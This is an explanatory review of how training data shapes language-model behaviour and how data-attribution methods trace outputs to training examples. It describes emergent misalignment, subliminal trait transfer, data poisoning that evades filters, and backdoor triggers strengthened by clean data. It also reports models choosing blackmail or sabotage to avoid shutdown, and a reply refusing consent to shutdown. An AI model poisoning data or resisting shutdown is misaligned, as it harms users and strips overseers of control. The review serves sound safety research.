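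The team also showed that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Enough fine-tuning could presumably teach a model what the filter removed. Filtering also depends on recognising the relevant documents, which is easier for a body of facts than for a trait such as hostility or dishonesty.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

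In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers called for AI to enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

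Fine-tuning on two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had the user ask for flawed examples for a security class. The insecure code alone is therefore not enough, and the effect depends on the model supplying it to someone who has not asked for it. Betley's team also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It helped with more of them but rarely volunteered hostile views.

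Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon showed that the effect doesn't require code or a very large model. They reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and it appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give someone flawed code without a warning, so fine-tuning on such code makes the malicious character more likely in all contexts. The security-class control supports this explanation, because the request gives a helpful character a reason to write the same code. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites another supporting result, in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt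 a Hitler persona. Other researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to such characters.

Soligo's team offers a different but compatible explanation, that the broad solution is easier for gradient descent to reach. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well elsewhere, but only by penalising changes to its answers on other topics. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. The general solution also fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the weights. This resembles the effect of weight decay in grokking, but it doesn't explain why general misalignment fits the data with less change to the weights. A malicious character already learned in pretraining would be one reason.

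### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The training examples in these experiments were visibly bad, but Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* summarises the method. The researchers fine-tune or prompt a model to express a trait, such as a love of owls. This "teacher" then answers unrelated prompts, for example by continuing lists of numbers. The researchers filter the answers and fine-tune a "student" on them.

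After training on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls, a small version of GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without this preference did not cause this increase. Student models also picked up preferences for other animals and for trees, as well as misalignment. Traits also passed to students when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

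Cloud's team proved that something like this must happen when teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly. Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and *g* the gradient of the output on some training input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g* · *d*. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights along *g*, in proportion to *g* · *d*, so

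movement of the student along *d* ∝ (*g* · *d*)²

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves their position in that direction unchanged.

The model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ shows how this affects other inputs. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights to (1.2, 1). The teacher's prediction for the input (1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.2, and we can treat this increase as the trait. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher predicts 2.2. The student's weights end at (1.1, 1.1), so it predicts 1.1 for (1, 0) and has picked up half of the trait without training on that input.

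In a real network the gradients depend on the weights, so the proof fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. Consistent with this, when Cloud's team trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the Qwen model picked up almost none of GPT-4o's traits. But the proof doesn't show which features of a number list carry the trait in a language model. One hypothesis is that some numbers share internal directions with the word "owl". Another is that the teacher's prompt acts like a fixed vector added to its residual stream, and that the student learns a similar vector by imitating the teacher.

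#### Transfer between different models

Draganov and colleagues found a version that does pass between different models. A teacher, either Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, gave brief answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a standard dataset, while following a hidden instruction to feel positive about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then every answer in which another model detected positive feeling towards it. The remaining examples looked harmless, such as one that explained an API as "A software intermediary."

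They trained four students on these answers and asked each one 50 variations of a question about its favourites. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and target worked, although GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin. Controls trained on answers written without the hidden instruction almost never named the target. The table gives results for three more students, each trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3. Their controls all scored 0%.

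| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 96% | 12% |

Shared starting weights cannot explain transfer from Gemma to Llama or Qwen. Exact wording cannot be the whole explanation either, because the effect persisted when another model paraphrased every answer. It also persisted after filtering based on knowledge of the target and how the attack worked. A classifier trained to recognise the poisoned answers assigned them to the correct one of five groups only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

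The student more likely picks up the preference from the content and style of the answers. In the dataset favouring the United Kingdom, a list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", where an American might have written "trash bags". The effect was also much stronger with open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more freedom. After training on 5,000 answers to such prompts, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open prompts.

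*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 26 November 2026) reported a method, GradDiff, that can identify the hidden trait without knowing the target in advance. According to an AI-written summary of the work, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), GradDiff found the themes of British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history for the four targets. This supports the idea that faint traces of content and style carry the trait.

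The same summary describes replacing poisoned answers with clean answers to the same prompts. Replacing the 1% that the team's best method selected cut mentions of the target from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% left them at 61%. A small share of the answers seems to account for much of the effect, although earlier filters could not identify them from their text. These experiments used Gemma 3 as both teacher and student, so they don't establish how the trait passes between different models.

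#### Traits inherited in ordinary training

Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers from an older one, so unwanted traits might spread without any attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a Gemini model that tended to confuse dates and to choose blackmail in a contrived test. Removing certain prompts from its fine-tuning data did not stop either behaviour, but keeping those prompts and having a different model answer them stopped both.

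This difference may arise because the new answers teach another behaviour, whereas deletion leaves similar signals in the rest of the data. Engels and Nanda list several other hypotheses, including mild examples that filters miss, subliminal learning and inference about the assistant's character. They do not know which data points are responsible.

koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, gives a further example. The teacher was a Qwen model trained to favour gambles, which sometimes rationalised breaking a rule in order to take one. Students from three model families picked up the habit from its answers. It could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so that no answer in the data broke a rule.

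Distillation does not pass on every trait, however. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to teach financial reasoning to other models. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls, but its students were no more censored after training than before. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells finance models, and they tested one narrow subject. Other researchers have transferred political censorship between models, so whether censorship transfers may depend on the training prompts.

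### When clean data strengthens a poisoned set

The rest of the training data can also change what a model learns from a set of examples. In Hubble, a larger corpus weakened memorisation. Draganov and colleagues likewise found that the effect of poisoned answers depended on their share of the data rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. They cite earlier work that found the opposite for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase. Clean answers may counteract a general preference, but they give the model little information about how to respond to a trigger they never contain.

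Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation" prompts so that a model will link the cheating to the instruction instead of learning to cheat in general.

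After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before. When the examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were honest solutions with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but did not change under the ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. A simplified version predicts a trait from two clues, the task and the trigger:

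trait = 3*b* (if the task is present) + *c* (if the trigger is present)

The factor of 3 makes the task the more prominent clue. Every poisoned example has both clues and a target of 1, so fitting them requires 3*b* + *c* = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait, so the trigger produces only 0.1 in settings without the task. Adding clean examples, which have the task without the trigger and a target of 0, forces *b* to 0 and *c* to 1, and the trigger then produces the full trait wherever it appears.

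The accompanying paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), supports this explanation with a test in which models learned to respond in German. Removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect, which was strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned data. Betley's team had seen a similar pattern in 2025, after training a model on insecure code with a trigger and secure code without it. When the trigger was present, this model was misaligned more often than one trained only on insecure code. The evidence so far comes from small models and purpose-built datasets, but it shows that auditing a dataset in isolation can miss a backdoor.

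### Training on reasons

Developers also want some behaviour to generalise broadly. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets for correcting this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

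| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant refused the unethical option in all the datasets of similar dilemmas. To get the reasoning, the researchers added an instruction about ethics and openness to the prompt while generating the answers, then removed it before training. Results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the gain did not come from extra data.

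The advice dataset is even more striking, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to discuss it. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on test-like datasets up to 28 times as large. Training on data that resembles a test can therefore improve the score while leaving much of the underlying problem, and it makes the test less useful for detecting that problem.

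Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions alone. Their experiments suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters too. Claude wrote the advice used for training, then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the unrevised answers gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, although they also contained advice about ethical problems. The revision may have improved both the values in the answers and the explanations, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

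The researchers think the model misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When it acted on its own with tools, they suggest, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not written to resemble the tests.

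The main alternative explanation is that other parts of training rewarded bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reject this partly because alignment improved during later reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the special documents. But those runs used only tasks designed to encourage harmless behaviour, so they are weak evidence about tasks that reward success at coding or other work. The team does not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

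In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of earlier documents more cleanly. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about how an assistant should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then generalise to different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier.

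## Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour

The experiments in the previous section test particular examples that researchers already suspect of influencing the model. When a model does something unexpected, its developers often don't know which of millions of training documents to suspect. Data attribution gives every training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output.

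### Retraining without each example

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training again and comparing the outputs. Suppose we fit a model with a single weight θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average squared error. The best fit is their mean, 4. Without the 10, the best fit is 2, so removing that example lowers the fit by 2.

Scoring every training example this way is impractical for a language model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) counts 365 million examples in the English part of C4, a standard web corpus, so scoring them all would take 365 million pretraining runs. Even spot checks take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical behaviour to training data, reports that checking its scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

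Leave-one-out scores can also mislead when examples overlap. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, although removing both would make the model lose the fact. "Datamodels" deal with this. To build one, researchers train the model on many random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that uses the list of included examples to predict the model's output. Datamodels predict the effect of removing whole groups of examples well, but *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) estimates that an accurate formula may need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

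### Two questions about an example's effect

An example's effect also depends on when the model trains on it. Suppose gradient descent fits the four numbers in a single pass, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then moves θ a fifth of the way towards the current number. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 10, θ ends at 2.84, and skipping the 10 would leave it at 1.05, a change of −1.79. If the order is 10, 1, 2, 3, θ ends at 2.07, and skipping the 10 changes the result by only −1.02, because the later steps partly undo the 10's effect. Averaged over all 24 orders, skipping the 10 changes θ by −1.39.

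We can ask how removing an example would change the result on average over fresh training runs, or how it would have changed this particular run, with the same starting weights and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call the second question "single-model" attribution in *MAGIC*. They point out that no method can predict from the data alone how one fresh run will differ from the average, because the random seed causes that difference. With the seed fixed, only the data can change the result, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Averaging single-model answers over several seeds gives the average effect, but nobody can work out the effect on a particular model from the average.

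Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. The answers can be very different. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored the same blocks of text in several training runs of a small language model learning arithmetic. The rankings of the blocks were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09) between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect, while someone investigating why a released model misbehaved needs the answer for that model.

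### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning from statistics. The idea is to change an example's weight in the loss very slightly and calculate how the best solution moves. For an example *z* in a dataset of *n* examples, training minimises

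average loss over all *n* examples + ε × (loss on *z*)

With ε = 0 this is the original loss. Each example has weight 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z* completely. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. At the best solution, the gradient of this sum is zero: ∇(average loss) + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0.
2. When ε changes, the weights θ must move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives *H* × dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss.
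3. Solving this gives dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
4. Removing *z* means a change of −1/*n* in ε, so the weights change by about (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. Any output *f* changes by about ∇*f* · (change in the weights).

In the example with four numbers, the loss on the 10 is (θ − 10)². Its gradient at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and *H* is 2. The estimated change is therefore (1/4) × (−12)/2 = −1.5, whereas the true change is −2.

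The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Each number contributes 2 to the total curvature, and θ moves less when the total is higher. Removing the 10 takes away its pull of 12 but also lowers the total curvature from 8 to 6. The formula divides 12 by 8 and gives a decrease of 1.5, while the correct calculation divides 12 by 6 and gives a decrease of 2. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 minus the example's share of the curvature. Here the share is 2/8, so the corrected estimate is −1.5/0.75 = −2. In a dataset of a million similar examples, each contributes about a millionth of the curvature, so the correction hardly matters.

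The last step of the derivation adds another approximation. Suppose the output of interest is the squared error on a new number, 5. At θ = 4 this error is 1 and its slope is −2, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will raise the error by (−2) × (−1.5) = 3. It actually rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The predicted change has the right sign but is far too small, because the slope changes as θ moves. For a new number of 1, the formula predicts a change of −9 and the true change is −8. Including the 10 in the training data therefore reduces the error on 5 but increases it on 1.

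Koh and Liang interpret *H* as the resistance of the other examples. A gradient has more influence if it points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain. They show why *H* matters using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without *H*⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7, but the full formula shows that many of them made the model less confident.

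### Scaling up the Hessian

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. In large networks, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and there may be more than one. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, the data determine only the sum of the weights, so *H* has no inverse. The usual remedy is to replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*, where *G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network as linear in its weights. The damping term λ*I* adds a little curvature in every direction, so an inverse always exists.

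This changes what the score means. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that the new formula estimates how the final weights would move to fit the example a little better or worse, with a penalty for changing other outputs or moving far. Because the formula does not replay the training run, they expect it to miss events such as the formation of a circuit. A repetitive document that helped induction heads form early in training might get a score near zero.

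The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using iterative methods, but these can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. In an MLP layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters through the weight multiplied by the gradient at the unit it leads to. EK-FAC treats these two factors as independent within a layer, and treats the layers as independent of one another. It then needs only two small tables for each layer, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at the outputs do.

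For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table of curvatures would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables together have about 34 million. EK-FAC combines the small tables to find the main directions of curvature, then measures the curvature along each direction separately, which takes another 17 million numbers.

Grosse and colleagues used this method to study models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a maximum of 300 million in earlier work. They analysed only the MLP layers, which may have left out fairly little of the influence. In the small model tested in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), the attention weights made up 25% of the weights analysed but accounted for 14.5% of the influence.

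Even if the Hessian takes little compute, calculating a gradient for every training example takes about as much as pretraining the model. Researchers usually reuse each gradient for dozens of outputs and search only a sample of the corpus, which may leave out the most influential documents.

### Compressing the gradients

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues developed, makes the gradients themselves smaller. It has five steps:

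1. Treat the network as linear around its final weights, as in the neural tangent kernel. Each example's gradient then acts as its list of features.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which might shrink a billion numbers to ten thousand. Random projections of this kind nearly preserve the dot products between gradients, and the later steps depend only on these.
3. Calculate each example's influence in the resulting small linear model.
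4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random half or other share of the data, and average the results.
5. Set very small scores to zero, on the assumption that most examples have no real effect on a given output.

The third step uses the formula

scores = φ(*z*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ*Q*

Here φ(*z*) is the compressed gradient of the output, and each row of Φ is the compressed gradient of a training example. ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, but with ten thousand features it has only 100 million entries. For each training example, *Q* contains 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right answer, so examples the model already gets right with confidence have little influence. Park and colleagues dropped the correction for an example's share of the curvature because including it made little difference.

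Because TRAK averages over several networks, it estimates how training examples affect new training runs rather than one particular model. In tests on image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT model, it was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically for models with fewer weights than training examples. Treating the network as linear causes substantial errors, but the estimates still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can make even these two groups indistinguishable.

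Compression also lets researchers compute the gradients once and reuse them for every new question. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* introduces one such method, TrackStar, and uses it to search all of C4 (about 160 billion tokens) for the sources of facts in an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Following the training run

Influence functions and TRAK look at trained weights. Other methods look at the path that training took. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates the effect of a step from a dot product of gradients, much as the tangent kernel does, and adds up these estimates over saved checkpoints:

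score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*f*)

TracIn is simple and needs no Hessian, but it ignores what happens to a change after the step that made it. In the single-pass example with the 10 first, the first step raises θ by 2, and TracIn would attribute the whole increase to the 10. Each of the next three steps multiplies that contribution by 0.8, so 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02 remains at the end.

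Unrolling methods include this later history. For an example that the model trained on at step *t*, the formula set out by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, is

change in *f* if step *t* skips *z* ≈ learning rate × ∇*f* · [product of (*I* − learning rate × *H*) over all later steps] · ∇*L*(*z*)

In the example, *H* is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so every factor in the product is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

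Earlier methods that estimate a training example's effect by tracing it through later steps assumed plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. A change at one step therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the weights. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for both. When they continued to train GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the formula raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, so these methods are least reliable for examples from early in a long run.

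MAGIC avoids such approximations by differentiating through the whole training process. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the finished model's output as a function of the weights given to the training examples, all of which start at 1. The gradient of this function, or metagradient, is exactly the influence of each example on that run. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), computes it by starting with the gradient of the output at the last training step and working backwards. At each step, it restores the model's weights and the batch, records how much the output depends on each example in the batch, and passes the gradient back to the previous step.

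When researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation with the results of retraining of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. The predictions get worse as researchers remove more data, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

MAGIC needs a training process whose result changes smoothly with the data, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes do not have this property. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps is often enough to provide it, but MAGIC can then attribute only what the model learned after those steps.

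MAGIC also has trouble with long training runs. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Capping the metagradient kept the scores finite, but they no longer predicted the results of retraining. Scores computed over windows of 100 steps did predict those results. For now, MAGIC can estimate how examples in a short stretch of pretraining affect a model, but it cannot do this for the whole run.

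For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC for a single output, but their running time hardly rises with more outputs, so they would become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends metagradients to many outputs at once.

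| Method | Cost | Access needed, besides the data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One training run per example | Full training recipe | None, but overlapping examples hide each other's effects |
| Datamodels | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Full training recipe | Effects of examples add up |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | One estimate of curvature, then a gradient per example | Final weights | Changes are small and stay near the final weights |
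| TRAK | A gradient per example for each of several models | Several trained models, or checkpoints of one | The network is nearly linear around its final weights |
| TracIn | A gradient per example at each checkpoint | Checkpoints and learning rates | Later steps preserve the effect of earlier ones |
| Unrolling | Grows with the number of training steps | Full record of the run, including optimiser settings | Each step responds linearly to small changes |
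| MAGIC | Three to five training runs per output | Ability to replay the run exactly | The result changes smoothly with the data |

People outside a company rarely have the access these methods require. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether a stand-in model trained on the same data could replace the target model. The stand-in worked if it had the same type of architecture, even at a different size. Stand-ins with a different architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the target model's outputs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) likewise finds that training data affects models similarly across model sizes.

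Zhang and colleagues also got useful scores from untrained networks. This is plausible because even an untrained network's tangent kernel reflects its architecture. The result suggests that attribution methods partly measure general similarity between examples rather than anything the model learned.

### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Developers often want to explain a general tendency, such as flattery, and any one reply is a poor stand-in for it. Influence scores for a single reply tend to favour training examples that share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead attribute an internal direction that represents the trait, such as a persona vector or a sparse-autoencoder feature. They replace the gradient of the output with the gradient of the activation along that direction, *v*:

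concept influence = ∇(activation along *v*) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the influential training examples by topic. With ordinary influence functions, the topics were legal terms, tax relief and cooking. With Concept Influence, they were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and the examples behind them came almost entirely from the harmful half of the training data.

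The researchers then tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, each half harmful and half harmless. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered the model's "evil" score, as judged by another model, more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make the model more misaligned than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, this raised the score from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

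Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, taking about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of it. "Projection difference", which took 142 seconds, measures how much further a training answer lies along *v* than the model's own answer to the same prompt. "Vector filter", which took 57 seconds, uses only the training answer.

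The fast methods worked well when the harmful examples resembled the trait. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data were school mathematics problems with wrong solutions, because the model does not represent an incorrect sum as evil, even if training on many of them makes it behave worse. The vector filter did best on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on all of OpenAssistant, a collection of human conversations, raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

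This method is reliable only if the model uses the chosen direction when it misbehaves. Otherwise, an example can strengthen the direction without contributing to the behaviour.

### Reversing the question

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method for tracing a given output back to training examples. It copies the model twice, then uses ten steps of gradient descent to make one copy more likely to produce the output and ten steps of gradient ascent to make the other less likely to. Each training example's score is the difference between its losses under the two copies.

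The method relies on the "mirrored influence hypothesis", that training on an example affects an output about as much as training on the output would affect the example. For small changes, this follows from the influence formula. If *f* is the loss on the output, ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*) has the same value when the output and the example swap places. The researchers only need the loss on each training example, which takes much less computation than its gradient, but they have to go through the data again for every output.

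Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small models trained on Wikipedia summaries or on novels. They took one training step on the ten highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For the Wikipedia model, the change was 78% with DABGO, 57% with a standard keyword search and 9% with a simplified version of TrackStar, the same as for random examples. Keyword search did better when they used only the top example.

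This test is somewhat biased towards DABGO, because a training step on the selected examples is very close to what the method measures. The team also retrained without the selected passages for four texts from the novels model, which is stronger evidence, and DABGO also did better there. However, the score does not show the direction of the change, so a high-ranking example may have made the text either more or less likely.

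### What influence studies have found about facts and reasoning

Grosse and colleagues tested whether large models reproduce their training data or combine ideas from it. The influence on a typical answer was spread over many documents, which counts against simple reproduction. In larger models, the influential passages were also related to the answer in more abstract ways. One answer they studied was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story about a lonely computer named Hal whose crew is about to leave, and another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

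The researchers conclude from cases like this that such replies come from imitating characters in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. The evidence is suggestive, but they computed influence on the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned assistant that gave the reply, so their scores could not show whether fine-tuning had contributed.

They also found that training text had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This implies that a sentence naming a country and then its capital would help a model asked for the capital, but one naming the capital first would hardly help.

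*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to compare which documents influence a model's factual answers and which influence its reasoning. For two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, it ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated influence on answers to 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others asked the model to do two-step arithmetic, find the slope between two points, or solve a linear equation.

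For factual questions, the models relied on different documents for each question. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, so the difference between these percentages means little.

For reasoning questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top documents, even when they existed elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope question usually also influenced slope questions with different numbers. Many of the top documents for these questions explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code. Relative to how much information the answer contained, individual documents also had less influence than they did for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures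 from many documents instead of looking up stored answers.

The contrast between facts and reasoning is convincing because the same method produced both results. It is less certain what the influential documents contributed. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that this study and the one that introduced TrackStar did not explicitly verify that high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the behaviour. A document can also state a fact without having taught it to the model. Kowal and colleagues cite work in which keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding text containing a given fact, which shows that finding relevant text and finding causes are different tasks.

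Lee and colleagues could directly test a similar idea about reasoning because they controlled the training data. Half of the text came from the web, and the other half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single sums, instructions in words and traces of computer code. The model was trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and tested on problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as (7 + 45) × 3. The researchers took a 152-million-parameter model that was beginning to solve the test problems and continued training it with one format removed.

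| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Instructions in words | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples and single sums had also appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks by attribution score. This pattern held across runs, although the rankings of individual blocks did not. The result fits the idea that models learn procedures from demonstrations, but the worked examples had the same format as the test, so removing them may also have stopped the model from learning how to write its answers.

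Ruis and colleagues found far more code than expected among both the documents that most helped reasoning and those that most harmed it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, removing code traces made little difference. But when they pretrained one smaller model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic, the model that started with code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. Early training on code may therefore help a model learn arithmetic faster, and scores from the arithmetic stage alone cannot show this effect.

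Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could improve models' reasoning by choosing pretraining data that demonstrate many different procedures. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions against simply adding more of the data with the highest influence scores, because the examples that most influenced a model may not be the ones it should train on next.

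## Testing whether attribution scores are right

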